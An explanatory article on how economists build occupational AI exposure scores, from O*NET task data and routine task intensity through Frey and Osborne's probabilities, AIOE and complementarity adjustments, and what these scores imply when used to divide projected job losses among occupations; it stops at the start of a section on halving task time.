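# Occupational AI exposure scores and their use in dividing job losses among occupations

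## Tasks, occupations and what an exposure score is

An occupational AI exposure score estimates how much of an occupation's work artificial intelligence (AI) could do, could speed up or is already used for. Economists compute such scores for hundreds of occupations at a time, mostly from American descriptions of what people do at work. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi, 2026) reports that the OECD, the International Labour Organization (ILO), the International Monetary Fund and the World Economic Forum all rely on frameworks of this kind to describe which workers AI may affect.

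Some economists also use the scores as weights. They assume that AI will eliminate a certain number of jobs in a country, then divide that number among occupations so that the more exposed ones lose a larger share of their jobs. Whether this division makes sense depends on what goes into a score, and most scores begin with tasks.

### Occupations as bundles of tasks

A task is a unit of work that produces something, such as issuing a ticket. A skill is a worker's capability for doing tasks. *The "Task Approach" to Labor Markets* (Autor, 2013) separates the two because the match between them can change. In the task approach, each task goes to whichever worker or machine can do it at the lowest cost, so the assignment shifts as machines improve or wages change. Older economic models gave workers and machines fixed roles in production. An occupation is a bundle of tasks, and a new machine may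 take over only some of them.

Autor gives the example of airline gate agents. Check-in machines print boarding passes and assign seats, which agents used to do, but computers also let agents rebook stranded passengers quickly. A single verdict on how computers affect gate agents would obscure that the technology replaced them in some tasks and helped them in others.

Much of the change that computers brought to American work was in the tasks people did within occupations, while job titles stayed the same. *Estimating time spent on work tasks* (Hatgis-Kessell, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) cites a well-known finding by Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane that work shifted from routine tasks toward analytic and interactive ones between 1960 and 1998, and that this shift happened overwhelmingly within occupations.

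Researchers could score industries instead of occupations, but they would miss effects on some groups of workers. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) gives the example of secretaries, who do much the same work in a hospital as in a steel firm. A technology that automates secretarial tasks might have little effect on any one industry but a large effect on secretaries.

### What O*NET records

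The tasks usually come from O*NET, the Occupational Information Network, a free public database that the US Department of Labor sponsors. It lists 1,016 occupational titles and has data on 923 of them, including the knowledge, skills and abilities each requires. It also has more than 19,000 task statements, which for massage therapists include maintaining treatment records and referring clients to other therapists. O*NET groups the statements into over 2,000 "detailed work activities", then groups those into 325 intermediate activities and 41 general ones.

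Workers and occupational experts rate the tasks. In O*NET's *Scales, Ratings, and Standardized Scores*, importance runs from 1 ("not important") to 5 ("extremely important"), relevance is the proportion of workers who say the task is part of their job, and frequency is how often they do it. A task is "core" if at least 67% of workers call it relevant and its average importance is 3 or more, and "supplemental" otherwise. None of these scales measures how many hours workers spend on a task.

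Autor had used the database heavily and called himself "at best only moderately comfortable" with it. Some of its questions are hard to answer. One scale for "systems evaluation" put understanding why a client dislikes a product at level 4 and evaluating a computer system's performance at level 6, though the second isn't clearly harder. A deeper problem is that every worker in an occupation gets the same task list, though no two jobs are quite alike. The lists also become outdated. The August 2026 release updated task ratings for 205 occupations, according to the database's *What's New?* page, while its *Task Ratings* file covers 911.

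### Occupation codes and crosswalks

A researcher needs employment counts to say how many workers a score applies to, and the task database has none. The counts come from agencies such as the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), which use a separate list of occupations. BLS's *Standard Occupational Classification* (SOC) sorts all workers into 867 detailed occupations by the work they do, not by their education or job title. BLS gives the example of "painter", which could mean a fine artist, someone who paints buildings or the operator of a spraying machine. Each has a different code.

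A crosswalk is a table that converts one such list into another. Even within the United States, the conversion takes some judgement, because O*NET splits some SOC occupations into finer specialties. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* (2026) averages 911 detailed O*NET occupations into 786 SOC codes. It gives each specialty equal weight because nobody publishes employment counts for them, so a tiny specialty can move the average as much as a large one.

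The codes also change over time. The 2018 SOC divided some occupations from the 2010 version and merged others, and BLS's *Explanatory note on the crosswalk from the 2010 SOC to the 2018* version marks which were divided and which were merged. Without new task data, a researcher with an old score for a divided occupation can only give all the resulting occupations the same score. Under BLS's timetable, another revision may come into use in 2028.

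Applying the scores to another country's data is harder. Most European data use the International Standard Classification of Occupations (ISCO), which is much coarser than the American SOC. BLS's *Crosswalk between the International Standard Classification of Occupations (ISCO-08) and the 2010 SOC* (2012) matches 840 American codes to 425 international ones. Among the matches it lists as weak, it puts fundraisers with debt collectors, with the note "Nowhere else in ISCO to put this SOC", and computer research scientists with systems analysts. In *Occupation classifications crosswalks* (2016), which the Polish research institute IBS offers for European data, a code in either classification may match many in the other.

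Even a perfect crosswalk would carry over American tasks. ILO's *Workers' exposure to AI* (2026) warns that people with the same job title can do quite different work in different countries. A score for Polish clerks based on American task lists therefore depends partly on the assumption that Polish clerks work like American ones.

### From task scores to an occupation's score

Once each task has a score, the occupation's score is a weighted average:

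occupation's score = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ

Here s₁ is the score of the first task, w₁ is its weight, and so on through all n tasks. The weights add up to 1. Some indices average over abilities instead of tasks, with a formula of the same form.

A hypothetical clinic receptionist has three tasks and a 40-hour week. Each task gets a score on a common scale for exposure to language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. The score is 1 if a chatbot alone could at least halve the time the task takes without loss of quality, 0.5 if it would need additional software to do so, and 0 otherwise.

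| Task | Task score | Importance (1–5) | Hours a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering emails | 1 | 3 | 8 |
| Updating patient records | 0.5 | 4 | 12 |
| Receiving patients at the desk | 0 | 5 | 20 |

The occupation's score depends on how the tasks are weighted, even though the receptionist's work stays the same. Weighting the tasks by time gives (0.2 × 1) + (0.3 × 0.5) + (0.5 × 0) = 0.35. Weighting them by importance, with each rating divided by the sum of the ratings, 12, gives about 0.42. Weighting them equally gives 0.50.

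*What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026) computes an exposure index with and without importance weights and finds a correlation of 0.9995 between the two versions, so the weights hardly matter for that index. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues instead weight tasks by estimated hours, which changes the results a lot. For massage therapists, 44% of tasks count as exposed under a widely used weighting that gives supplemental tasks half the weight of core ones, but those tasks, mostly planning and record-keeping, take up only 16% of working time. Across all occupations, time weights change 11 of the 25 occupations ranked most exposed and shift the top of the list from clerical toward analytical work.

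This is probably because importance ratings use a narrow five-point scale, so weighting by them gives a result close to a simple average, whereas one task can take ten times as long as another. The hours are estimates. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues combine survey data on frequency with a language model's judgement of which of two tasks takes longer, and they check the results against workers' reports in only some occupations. Even so, the share of working time seems the better weight to aim for in questions about labour, because employers pay for hours.

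### Between capability and job loss

A score of 0.35 does not mean that 35% of receptionists will lose their jobs, or that AI would save 35% of their time. If a chatbot halves the time a receptionist spends on emails, the receptionist gains four hours, or 10% of the week. If the clinic also buys software that halves the time spent on records, the total gain is ten hours, or 25%. Mouchel and colleagues likewise describe their own index as a measure of where AI is applicable, not of the share of an occupation that it will automate.

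Several separate conditions must be met before exposure leads to job loss. The first is technical capability, meaning that an AI system can do the task or speed it up. A capability score measures only this condition.

The next is adoption, meaning that people actually use the system. Autor's example is the carmaker Nissan, which used many robots in its Japanese plants and far fewer in India, where the robots were just as capable but wages were about a tenth as high. Anthropic's *Labor market impacts of AI* (2026), from the company that makes the chatbot Claude, reports that actual use of AI still covers only a fraction of what is feasible. A usage score measures adoption from records or surveys, but it can understate it. Little use of Claude for a legal task, for example, may only mean that lawyers prefer a specialist product. California Policy Lab's *Technical Appendix Tracking AI Related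 Job Loss Using Unemployment Insurance Claims Data* (2026) measures "potential" and "observed" exposure separately.

Time saved is also a separate measure. A receptionist who uses the chatbot for half the emails saves two hours instead of four, and may spend some of that time checking the drafts. *AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) reviews the experiments and finds productivity gains of roughly 20 to 60% in controlled trials, 15 to 30% in field experiments, and generally less in studies of ordinary workplaces.

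Labour demand is the amount of labour that employers want at given wages. A labour-demand shock is a change in that amount, before pay adjusts and workers move. Saving time can raise or lower this demand. Suppose each visit to the clinic now takes 10% less of the receptionist's time. If the number of visits stays the same, the clinic wants 10% fewer hours. If lower prices bring in 11% more patients, it wants about as many hours as before. According to del Rio-Chanona and colleagues, the outcome depends on how strongly customers respond to lower prices, how much of the work the technology automates and whether new tasks appear.

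Job loss is the last step, and even a definite fall in labour demand does not determine its size. An employer who wants less labour can dismiss people, but can also leave vacancies open or cut hours. *Displacement Is Endogenous* (2026) simulates a labour market that starts with 250 positions, where firms may take on AI workers at 70% of the human wage. On average, 12.2 fewer people have jobs at the end than in the same market without AI. When the model makes firing prohibitively expensive, the loss is still 5.0, because firms use AI to fill openings that would have gone to people. When firms are free to fire, they dismiss about 22 workers per run, well above the net loss, because most of those workers find other jobs. The sizes depend on the model's assumptions, but in any labour market a count of dismissals misses the people whom firms never hired and includes people who were soon back in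 work.

### Automation and augmentation

Automation means that a machine does a task in place of a worker, as self-checkout machines do the work of cashiers, while augmentation means that it helps a worker do the task, as an autopilot helps a pilot. Many exposure scores do not clearly separate the two. If tasks are scored only on whether AI could halve the time they take, answering emails can get the same score whether a chatbot replies by itself or drafts replies for a receptionist to correct.

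Both automation and augmentation can be good or bad for jobs. If AI helps one receptionist do the work of two, a clinic may want fewer receptionists. Pay can also rise or fall. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues explain that a tool that takes over the easy parts of a job can make the remaining expertise more valuable, while one that lets novices do expert work brings in more competitors and can lower wages.

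### Why divide a total among occupations?

A forecast of total job losses does not show whose jobs would be lost, and governments need some idea of this before they can plan training, budget for benefits or decide which towns to help. *Will Wired Belts Become the New Rust Belts?*, by the Digital Planet research group at Tufts University, estimates that Americans could lose between $200 billion and $1.5 trillion in income, and breaks down job displacement by metropolitan area.

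The simplest way to divide job losses among occupations is proportional allocation, which sets each occupation's rate of loss at the same multiple of its exposure score. Its defenders consider exposure a reasonable guide to where losses would fall when nothing better is available. Its critics reply that adoption, customer demand and employers' choices differ so much among occupations that the most exposed may not lose the most jobs, and some might gain them. Even cautious users of the scores disagree about what they show. Brookings' *Measuring US workers' capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement* says that they do not predict displacement but do indicate where AI's effects on work will probably appear first, while the ILO brief says that they show technological susceptibility, not labour market outcomes. The dispute is over how closely job losses would follow the ranking of occupations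 by AI capability, given differences in adoption, time saved and labour demand.

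## Scores for computers, software and robots

Economists scored occupations for exposure to technology long before chatbots existed. The early scores assumed that a machine can take over work to the extent that someone can write down the rules for doing it. *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* (Autor, Levy and Murnane, 2003) gave this idea its standard form.

### Routine tasks

In their terms, a task is "routine" if a machine can do it by following explicit programmed rules. The word does not mean frequent or dull. Many adults drive through city traffic every day, but in 2003 nobody could write down rules for it, so driving was nonroutine, as was reading the handwriting on a cheque.

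| Kind of task | Examples | Expected effect of computers |
|---|---|---|
| Routine, information processing | Record-keeping, calculation, repetitive customer service | Replace workers |
| Routine, manual | Picking and sorting, repetitive assembly | Replace workers |
| Nonroutine, information processing | Medical diagnosis, legal writing, persuading, managing others | Make workers more productive |
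| Nonroutine, manual | Cleaning, truck driving | Little effect either way |

A small model of the economy explains the expected effects:

Q = (R + C)^(1−β) × N^β

Q is output, R and N are routine and nonroutine labour, C is computer capital, and β is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the importance of nonroutine work. Computers and routine labour are added together, so a firm can replace one with the other, and pay for routine work falls with the price of computers. More computing also makes nonroutine labour more productive, which raises its pay, so some people move from routine to nonroutine work. Nobody becomes unemployed, because the model assumes that every worker supplies a fixed amount of labour. The theory behind the routine measure therefore predicts that people will change the work they do, but it doesn't predict a total job loss that could be divided among occupations.

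Autor and colleagues measured tasks using the Dictionary of Occupational Titles, the predecessor of O*NET, in which government examiners had rated more than 12,000 occupations. They used five of its ratings, with working within set limits, tolerances or standards representing routine cognitive tasks and finger dexterity representing routine manual ones. The other three, mathematical reasoning, directing and planning activities, and eye-hand-foot coordination, represented nonroutine tasks.

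The shift away from routine work in the United States fits the theory. On a scale that puts the average for each kind of task at 50 in 1960, interactive tasks such as managing rose by 11.5 points between 1970 and 1998 and analytic tasks by 6.8, while routine cognitive tasks fell by 8.7 and routine manual tasks by 4.3. These figures count only people's movement between occupations and treat the tasks within each occupation as unchanged. Changes within occupations, measured by comparing the dictionary's 1977 and 1991 editions, accounted for almost half of the estimated effect of task shifts on demand for college-educated workers.

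The paper also tests whether industries with more routine work later used computers more. An industry with a routine share 10 percentage points higher in 1960 stood, on average, about 19 points higher in the 1997 ranking of computer use. But the routine share explained only about a tenth of the variation in computer use among 140 industries.

David Autor and David Dorn later condensed the five ratings into one number per occupation, called routine task intensity (RTI). "Abstract" tasks in their formula are the analytic and interactive ones together, and ln is the natural logarithm:

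RTI = ln(routine) − ln(manual) − ln(abstract)

Suppose a bookkeeper scores 6 for routine tasks, 1.5 for manual and 2 for abstract. The bookkeeper's RTI is 1.79 − 0.41 − 0.69 = 0.69. A cleaner who scores 2, 4 and 1 has an RTI of −0.69.

RTI works well for ranking occupations but cannot serve directly as a weight for job losses. It is negative for some occupations, and a share of job losses cannot be negative. Its zero point is also arbitrary. If a researcher doubles every occupation's abstract score by changing the units, every RTI falls by 0.69. The ranking stays the same, but the ratios between occupations change, and proportional allocation depends on those ratios. A researcher who wants to use RTI as a weight must first convert it, for example to a percentile rank, and the choice of conversion affects how the losses are divided.

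### The probability of computerisation

By the early 2010s, computers had begun to do tasks once considered nonroutine. In 2004 Levy and Murnane gave a left turn across oncoming traffic as an example of a task too complicated to reduce to rules. Six years later Google announced that it had fully autonomous cars. With enough data, machine learning could learn patterns that nobody had written down as rules.

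In *The Future of Employment*, Frey and Osborne (2013) identified three "engineering bottlenecks", or things machines still could not do: perceiving and handling objects in cluttered surroundings, creative intelligence, and social intelligence. They argued that everything else could already largely be automated in principle.

For "The Future of Employment", Frey and Osborne began by labelling 70 occupations by hand, with help from a group of machine-learning researchers. They gave an occupation a 1 if computer-controlled equipment could do all of its tasks, given enough data, and a 0 otherwise. They labelled only the occupations they felt most confident about.

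Next they chose nine O*NET variables to represent the bottlenecks. Finger dexterity, manual dexterity and work in cramped spaces represented perception and manipulation. Originality and fine arts represented creativity. The social variables were perceptiveness, negotiation, persuasion, and assisting and caring for others. Most of these ratings describe how demanding the work is. For manual dexterity, screwing in a light bulb is an example of a low level and open-heart surgery of a high one.

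They then trained a classifier, a statistical method that learns from labelled examples how to label new ones. For each occupation it estimates a number, f, which is higher the more the occupation resembles those labelled automatable. A standard formula turns f into a probability:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−f))

An f of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, and an f of 2 gives 0.88. For an occupation unlike any of the labelled ones, the method gives a probability closer to 0.5.

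Frey and Osborne tested the classifier by training it on half of the labelled occupations and having it predict the labels of the other half, repeating this with 100 random splits. It scored 0.89 on a measure where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. The test could show how well the classifier reproduced the experts' opinions, but not whether those opinions were right, and it covered only occupations on which the experts had firm opinions.

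The dexterity variables give some reason for doubt. The method included them as obstacles to automation, but both averaged higher in the occupations it put at high risk than in those at low risk. The 2003 study, by contrast, had used much the same rating of finger dexterity as a marker of routine work that could be automated.

The classifier produced probabilities for all 702 occupations with usable data, which together accounted for 138 million American jobs. Frey and Osborne called a probability above 0.7 high risk and one below 0.3 low risk. These cutoffs put 47% of employment at high risk, 19% at medium and 33% at low. The high-risk group included most workers in transport, logistics and office support, and many in production, sales and services. It also included paralegals, but lawyers were at low risk.

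The "probability of computerisation" is an estimate of how likely it is that machines could do an entire occupation. A value of 0.9 does not mean that machines could do 90% of the tasks. The 47% is the share of employment in occupations above the cut-off, not an average of the probabilities. An occupation with 100,000 workers therefore adds all of them to the total if its probability is 0.71 and none if it is 0.69. Many people mistook the 47% for a forecast that nearly half of all jobs would disappear.

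Frey and Osborne wrote that they made "no attempt to estimate how many jobs will actually be automated". They left out wages, the price of machines, regulation and public resistance, as well as cases where automating some tasks frees workers to do others. But they suggested that high-risk jobs could be automated over "perhaps a decade or two", and that the probabilities could serve as a rough timeline. The 70 labels used to train their classifier contained no dates, so there is little support for reading the probabilities as a timeline. A later network model of how workers move between occupations nevertheless used them as its measure of automation.

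### Scoring workers instead of occupations

Giving each occupation a single probability assumes that everyone in it faces the same risk. In *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries*, Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn (2016) dropped that assumption and estimated that 9% of American jobs were at high risk, using the same 70% cut-off that had produced the earlier estimate of 47%.

Arntz and colleagues used data from PIAAC, an international survey of adults' skills and what they do at work. They matched each American worker surveyed to the 2013 probabilities. Because the survey recorded only broad occupational groups, most workers matched several probabilities. The researchers estimated how the probabilities varied with workers' tasks and other characteristics, gave more weight to whichever of each worker's possible probabilities fitted best, and repeated the two steps until the weights stabilized.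 They then used the resulting equation to predict each worker's risk.

Much of the gap arises because people in occupations rated as automatable also do tasks that are hard to automate. Bookkeeping and accounting clerks had a 98% probability of automation in the 2013 scores, but only 24% of them could do their jobs with neither group work nor face-to-face contact. Retail salespeople had a probability of 92%, but only 4% could do their jobs with neither. If two bookkeepers do the same accounts but one also spends half the day with clients, the occupation-level method puts both at high risk, while the worker-level method may put only the one without client work at high risk.

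The statistical method probably also explains part of the gap. A regression's predictions usually vary less than the data it was fitted to, because its variables explain only part of the variation. The 2013 probabilities clustered near 0 and 1, whereas the worker-level estimates were closer to the middle. Such narrowing moves many workers below a 70% cut-off, whether or not their work is hard to automate. The regression also included education, income, gender and firm size, so differences in tasks do not explain the whole gap.

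Arntz and colleagues started from the 2013 probabilities, which were based on the experts' labels for 70 occupations, so the 9% is not an independent judgement of what machines can do. If the experts overestimated or underestimated the technology, the 9% reflects the same error.

The choice of method mattered just as much in other countries. Researchers who applied the American occupation scores elsewhere had estimated that 59% of German jobs and around 35% of Finnish jobs were at risk. The worker-level estimate for Germany was 12%, close to the 13% of German employees who said in a separate survey that a machine was likely to replace them. The worker-level estimates averaged 9% across 21 countries, ranging from 6% in South Korea and Estonia to 12% in Germany and Austria. This variation came mostly from workers in the same occupation doing different tasks in different countries, and differences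 in the mix of occupations explained little of it.

The gap between 47% and 9% matters less than it first appears when dividing job losses among occupations, because proportional allocation uses the ratios between their scores. Lowering every score by the same percentage would not change any occupation's share. Variation within occupations is a bigger problem, because even if bookkeepers as a group were assigned the right share of the losses, their score would not show which bookkeepers were most likely to lose their jobs.

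### Matching patents to tasks

The economist Michael Webb scored occupations using patents rather than hand-made labels, which depend on what experts believe machines can do. His method extracts verb-noun pairs from patent titles, such as "diagnose, disease" from a title about diagnosing diseases. It counts how often each pair appears among patents for a given technology and looks for similar pairs in O*NET's task statements. It groups related nouns so that "disease" can match "illness".

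In a made-up example, a nurse's task contains the pairs "monitor, patient" and "comfort, family". If the first makes up 0.2% of all the pairs in AI patents and the second never appears, the task's score is the average, 0.1%. The occupation's score is the average of its tasks' scores.

Webb did this separately for robots, software and AI, so each occupation has three scores. A warehouse job lifting and moving goods could score high for robots and low for AI, and a job reading medical scans could score the reverse. A single "automation" score would hide this difference. Schaal (2025), in *A theory-based AI automation exposure index*, reports that Webb found that AI is aimed mainly at high-skilled tasks, unlike earlier automation technologies.

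Patents are public, and using them doesn't require guessing about future technology. But many inventions never become products, and employers do not always adopt those that do. A verb and a noun also leave out a lot of context. For example, "diagnose, disease" could come from a patent for spotting one kind of blight on potato leaves, and matching it with a doctor's task would overstate what the invention could do.

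Webb's AI scores also agree only weakly with other AI exposure scores. According to Schaal, their correlation with AIOE, an index that links progress in AI applications to human abilities, is 0.31. In a linear fit, one score would account for about a tenth of the variation in the other.

### How the early scores did as forecasts

The closest precedent for using such scores to predict job losses comes from offshoring. In 2009 the economist Alan Blinder estimated that 22 to 29% of American jobs were "offshorable", meaning that employers could move them abroad, or would become so within a decade or two. According to Frey and Osborne, Blinder scored each occupation by judgement after reading its O*NET description. The features that kept a job in the country were a need to be at a particular place and a need for face-to-face contact.

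Blinder had reason to prefer judgement to a formula. Earlier rankings built mechanically from O*NET variables had put lawyers and judges among the easiest occupations to move abroad and data entry keyers among the hardest. But even a sensible ranking of which jobs employers could move was a poor forecast of losses. Anthropic's *Labor market impacts of AI* reports that most of the jobs judged vulnerable had kept growing a decade later. Blinder may still have been right about which jobs could be moved, since employers may decide that moving a job is not worth the trouble, and an occupation can grow even while some of its jobs go abroad. But assuming a large total loss and dividing it among occupations by offshorability would have assigned losses to many that went on to add jobs.

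The 2013 probabilities are harder to judge because they came with no predicted number of job losses and only a vague date. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the AI tools of the 2010s had raised fears of large job losses, but that widespread employment effects had not appeared. This is evidence against reading the 47% as a forecast for the decade. The ranking could still be right, since high-risk occupations could have done worse than others while total employment grew.

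The assumptions about technology can be checked more directly, and some have held up poorly. Frey and Osborne expected computers to take over legal writing and truck driving soon, but not persuasion. They thought it unlikely that highly creative occupations would be automated in the coming decades, and noted that programs had so far failed to pass for human even in typed conversation. ChatGPT appeared nine years later, and language models could soon hold fluent conversations and write stories, jokes and sales pitches. This weakened two of the three bottlenecks, at least for work done in text. The third, handling objects in cluttered surroundings, has lasted longer.

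The newer rankings differ greatly from the old ones. In the 2013 scores, risk fell steeply as pay and education rose, and managers, engineers and scientists were among the safest. Schaal used language models to rate about 19,000 O*NET tasks on features thought to make work easier or harder for AI, such as how much training data exists and how much unwritten knowledge the task needs. Management, engineering and science ranked as the most exposed, and the index had no positive relationship with indices from before large language models. Dividing job losses among occupations according to the 2013 probabilities would assign much of the loss to clerks, drivers and cashiers, while using Schaal's index would shift it towards managers and engineers.

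## Scores of what AI could do in each occupation

Most AI exposure scores are capability scores, which rate what AI could do in an occupation whether or not anyone uses it there. The main argument for scoring capability is that researchers can judge which tasks a technology could do before records of use and employment show much effect. Brynjolfsson, Mitchell and Rock (2018) point out in *What Can Machines Learn, and What Does It Mean for Occupations* that a technology with many uses can take years or even decades to produce much economic value, because firms must first reorganize their work around it. A government that waits for adoption to appear in the data may have little time left to prepare.

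A capability score can count help that AI could give but that nobody receives. For example, Mouchel and colleagues think the 48% exposure of general paediatricians in the most widely used capability scores may be too high.

Some evidence suggests that AI use follows capability. Murugan, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *The Jagged Global Economy*, averaged occupation scores over each country's workforce for 141 countries. The averages ranged from 0.14 in Burundi to 0.37 in Luxembourg, and a country that scored 0.10 higher typically had about 12 times as much Claude use per working-age person. This is weaker evidence about occupations than about countries, because rich countries with many office workers might use more AI for other reasons. The share of white-collar workers explains 91% of the variation in national exposure, and national income explains 77%.

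Capability scores come in two main families. One rates the human abilities that an occupation requires, and the other rates its tasks.

### Matching AI to human abilities

The best-known ability-based score is the AI Occupational Exposure index (AIOE). *Occupational, industry, and geographic exposure to artificial intelligence* (Felten, Raj and Seamans, 2021) builds it from ten applications of AI. Four involve language: reading comprehension, language modelling, translation and speech recognition. Three involve images: recognizing them, generating them and answering questions about them. The other three are abstract strategy games, real-time video games and the recognition of instrumental music.

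Felten and colleagues surveyed gig workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to link these applications to the 52 abilities in O*NET, which include oral comprehension, inductive reasoning and arm-hand steadiness. According to *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026), 200 people in the United States judged each application. The researchers used their answers to score how related each application was to each ability, from 0 to 1. Oral comprehension, for example, scored 0.89 with translation and 0.37 with image recognition.

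An ability's exposure, A, is the sum of its ten relatedness scores. The occupation's score is then a weighted average over the abilities:

AIOE = (A₁L₁I₁ + A₂L₂I₂ + … + A₅₂L₅₂I₅₂) / (L₁I₁ + L₂I₂ + … + L₅₂I₅₂)

L is the ability's prevalence in the occupation and I is its importance. O*NET rates prevalence on a scale up to 7 and importance on a scale up to 5, so the researchers divide each rating by its maximum to make the two count equally. For chief executives, oral comprehension has a prevalence of 4.88 and an importance of 4.5, which gives it a weight of 0.70 × 0.90 = 0.63. Speed of limb movement has a prevalence of 0, so its weight is 0.

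Dividing by the total weight matters because some occupations need many more abilities than others. Suppose reading has an exposure of 6 and hand steadiness an exposure of 2. The weights for reading and hand steadiness are 0.6 and 0.1 for physicists, and 0.6 and 0.6 for surgeons. The weighted sums are 3.8 for physicists and 4.8 for surgeons, so surgeons look more exposed only because surgery takes more abilities. Dividing by the total weights of 0.7 and 1.2 gives physicists a score of 5.4 and surgeons a score of 4.0. In the real data, surgeons had the third-highest sum and physicists the fourth-highest, but surgeons' final score puts them in the less exposed half of occupations.

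Like routine task intensity, AIOE can rank occupations but has no natural zero. The published scores have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so some are negative, and anyone who uses them as weights for job losses must first add a constant. Take two occupations with scores of 1 and −1. Adding 2 to each gives 3 and 1, so the more exposed occupation would lose jobs at three times the rate of the other. Adding 4 gives 5 and 3, and the ratio falls to 1.7. *Artificial Intelligence and income inequality in Ireland* (Doorley, O'Connor and colleagues, 2026) divides job losses using a version of AIOE, with the scores shifted so that the lowest is 0.

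The scores before standardization are all positive, but they need not be proportional to the amount of work AI could do. They are based on people's opinions of how closely an application relates to an ability, and a relatedness of 0.8 need not mean that AI could do twice as much work as a relatedness of 0.4.

After ChatGPT appeared, Felten, Raj and Seamans (2023) recalculated the index using language modelling alone in *How will Language Modelers like ChatGPT Affect Occupations and Industries?* The new scores had a correlation of 0.979 with the old ones, even though nine of the ten applications no longer counted, probably because the survey respondents linked almost every application most strongly to cognitive abilities. AIOE therefore depends heavily on how much an occupation relies on cognitive abilities and only slightly on which kind of AI is improving.

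In *AI Unboxed and Jobs* (2024), Engberg, Görg and colleagues made a version that changes from year to year. They tracked results on AI performance tests from 2010 to 2023 for nine of the ten applications and assumed that work with a lot of social interaction is less exposed. The most exposed occupations in their index are white-collar ones with little social contact.

### Adjusting for complementarity

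Lawyers and telemarketers have similar AIOE scores, but few people would expect AI to affect their jobs in the same way. Pizzinelli, Panton and colleagues (2023), in *Labor Market Exposure to AI*, a working paper from the International Monetary Fund, therefore lowered the score of occupations where they thought AI more likely to assist workers than to replace them. The result is the complementarity-adjusted index, C-AIOE:

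C-AIOE = AIOE × (1 − (θ − θmin))

Here θ (theta) measures an occupation's potential for complementarity, and θmin is the lowest θ of any occupation. The researchers computed θ from 11 O*NET ratings of working conditions and from O*NET's "job zones", which group occupations by the education, experience and training they require. They arranged these into six components:

| Component | What goes into it |
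|---|---|
| Communication | Face-to-face discussion, public speaking |
| Responsibility | Responsibility for outcomes, responsibility for others' health |
| Physical conditions | Work outdoors, physical closeness to others |
| Criticality | Consequences of errors, freedom to make decisions, frequency of decisions |
| Routine | Low degree of existing automation, unstructured work |
| Skills | Job zone |

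The maximum rating is 100. The researchers average the ratings within each of the six components, then average the six results and divide by 100 to get θ. The lowest θ is 0.31, for people who cut and trim materials by hand, and the highest is 0.78, for oral and maxillofacial surgeons. The median is 0.58.

Suppose three occupations each have an AIOE of 5. The one with the lowest θ keeps its score of 5, the one with the median θ gets 5 × (1 − 0.27) = 3.65, and the one with the highest θ gets 5 × (1 − 0.47) = 2.65. The adjustment can remove at most 47% of an occupation's score. The formula works only with positive AIOE values. At the median θ, it would raise a standardized score of −1 to −0.73.

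The adjustment changes which broad groups look most at risk. Managers and clerks have similar AIOE scores, but managers have a higher θ, so clerks have the highest C-AIOE scores. Highly paid workers are more exposed than others on AIOE, mostly because they work in occupations with a high θ. Jobs with high exposure and low complementarity are spread evenly across the earnings distribution.

C-AIOE is more relevant than AIOE to dividing job losses, but it depends on a forecast of how people will choose to use AI. Pizzinelli and colleagues expect societies to keep humans in charge where mistakes could do serious harm, as in flying aircraft or diagnosing disease. They chose the ratings by their own judgement and weighted the six components equally because they had no evidence for other weights. Leaving out any one component made little difference, which suggests that the index does not depend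 heavily on any one of them, though all six could be poor guides to replacement. The researchers also expect the adjustment to become less relevant as AI grows more accurate and people trust it more. A high θ does not protect individual workers who lack the skills to use AI.

### Scores from AI benchmarks

Some researchers use benchmarks, which are standard tests of AI systems, to connect AI with human abilities. Songül Tolan and colleagues published a benchmark-based index for Europe in 2021. As Doorley and colleagues describe it, the index links 328 benchmarks to cognitive abilities, and then to work tasks recorded in O*NET and two surveys of workers.

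The European Commission's Joint Research Centre updated this approach in *Revisiting the occupational impact of AI in the generative AI era* (2026), which links 352 benchmarks to 14 cognitive abilities, 108 tasks and 127 occupations for 2008 to 2024. Exposure grew exponentially in every broad group of occupations, though skilled occupations remained more exposed than elementary ones such as cleaning. The update weights each benchmark by how much AI researchers work on it, so part of the growth may reflect a boom in research rather than an equal improvement in what AI can do.

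The OECD's 2026 working paper *The OECD AI exposure measure* compares AI's capabilities with what each occupation requires in nine cognitive, social and physical domains. The difference is the occupation's "AI Capability Gap", so a smaller gap means higher exposure. Gaps are smallest for administrative work and routine information processing, and largest for work that requires judgement in context, understanding of other people and responsibility for complex decisions. Using the gaps as weights would require converting them so that smaller gaps give larger weights, which can be done in more than one way. With gaps of 1 and 2 on a hypothetical scale up to 5, subtracting each from 5 gives weights of 4 and 3, whereas dividing 1 by each gives 1 and 0.5.

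### Suitability for machine learning

Task-based scores rate whether a machine could do the work itself, rather than the abilities the work requires. Brynjolfsson and colleagues made an influential early one, called suitability for machine learning. They wrote 23 statements about what makes an activity easy or hard for machine learning and had crowd workers rate how far each statement applied to each of O*NET's 2,069 detailed work activities, from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"). The statements covered, among other things, whether the inputs and results of the work could be measured well enough for a machine to learn how they are connected, and whether the work was very physical, which lowered the score.

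Concierges and mechanical drafters scored highest, at 3.90, just ahead of morticians and funeral directors. Massage therapists scored lowest, at 2.78, followed by animal scientists and archaeologists. Economists scored 3.46, almost exactly the average.

Most occupations had similar scores because tasks suitable for machine learning and tasks unsuitable for it averaged out within each one. The standard deviation of scores was 0.11 between occupations but about 0.60 between tasks in the same occupation. Brynjolfsson and colleagues concluded that machine learning would fully automate few if any occupations, and that employers would gain most by redesigning jobs to separate the two kinds of task.

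These scores would work poorly as weights for dividing job losses. Half of all occupations score between 3.40 and 3.50, so dividing losses in proportion to the scores would give them almost identical rates of loss. Even concierges would lose jobs at only 1.4 times the rate of massage therapists. Subtracting 1 from every score, so that the scale starts at 0 instead of 1, would raise that ratio to 1.6.

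### Halving the time a task takes

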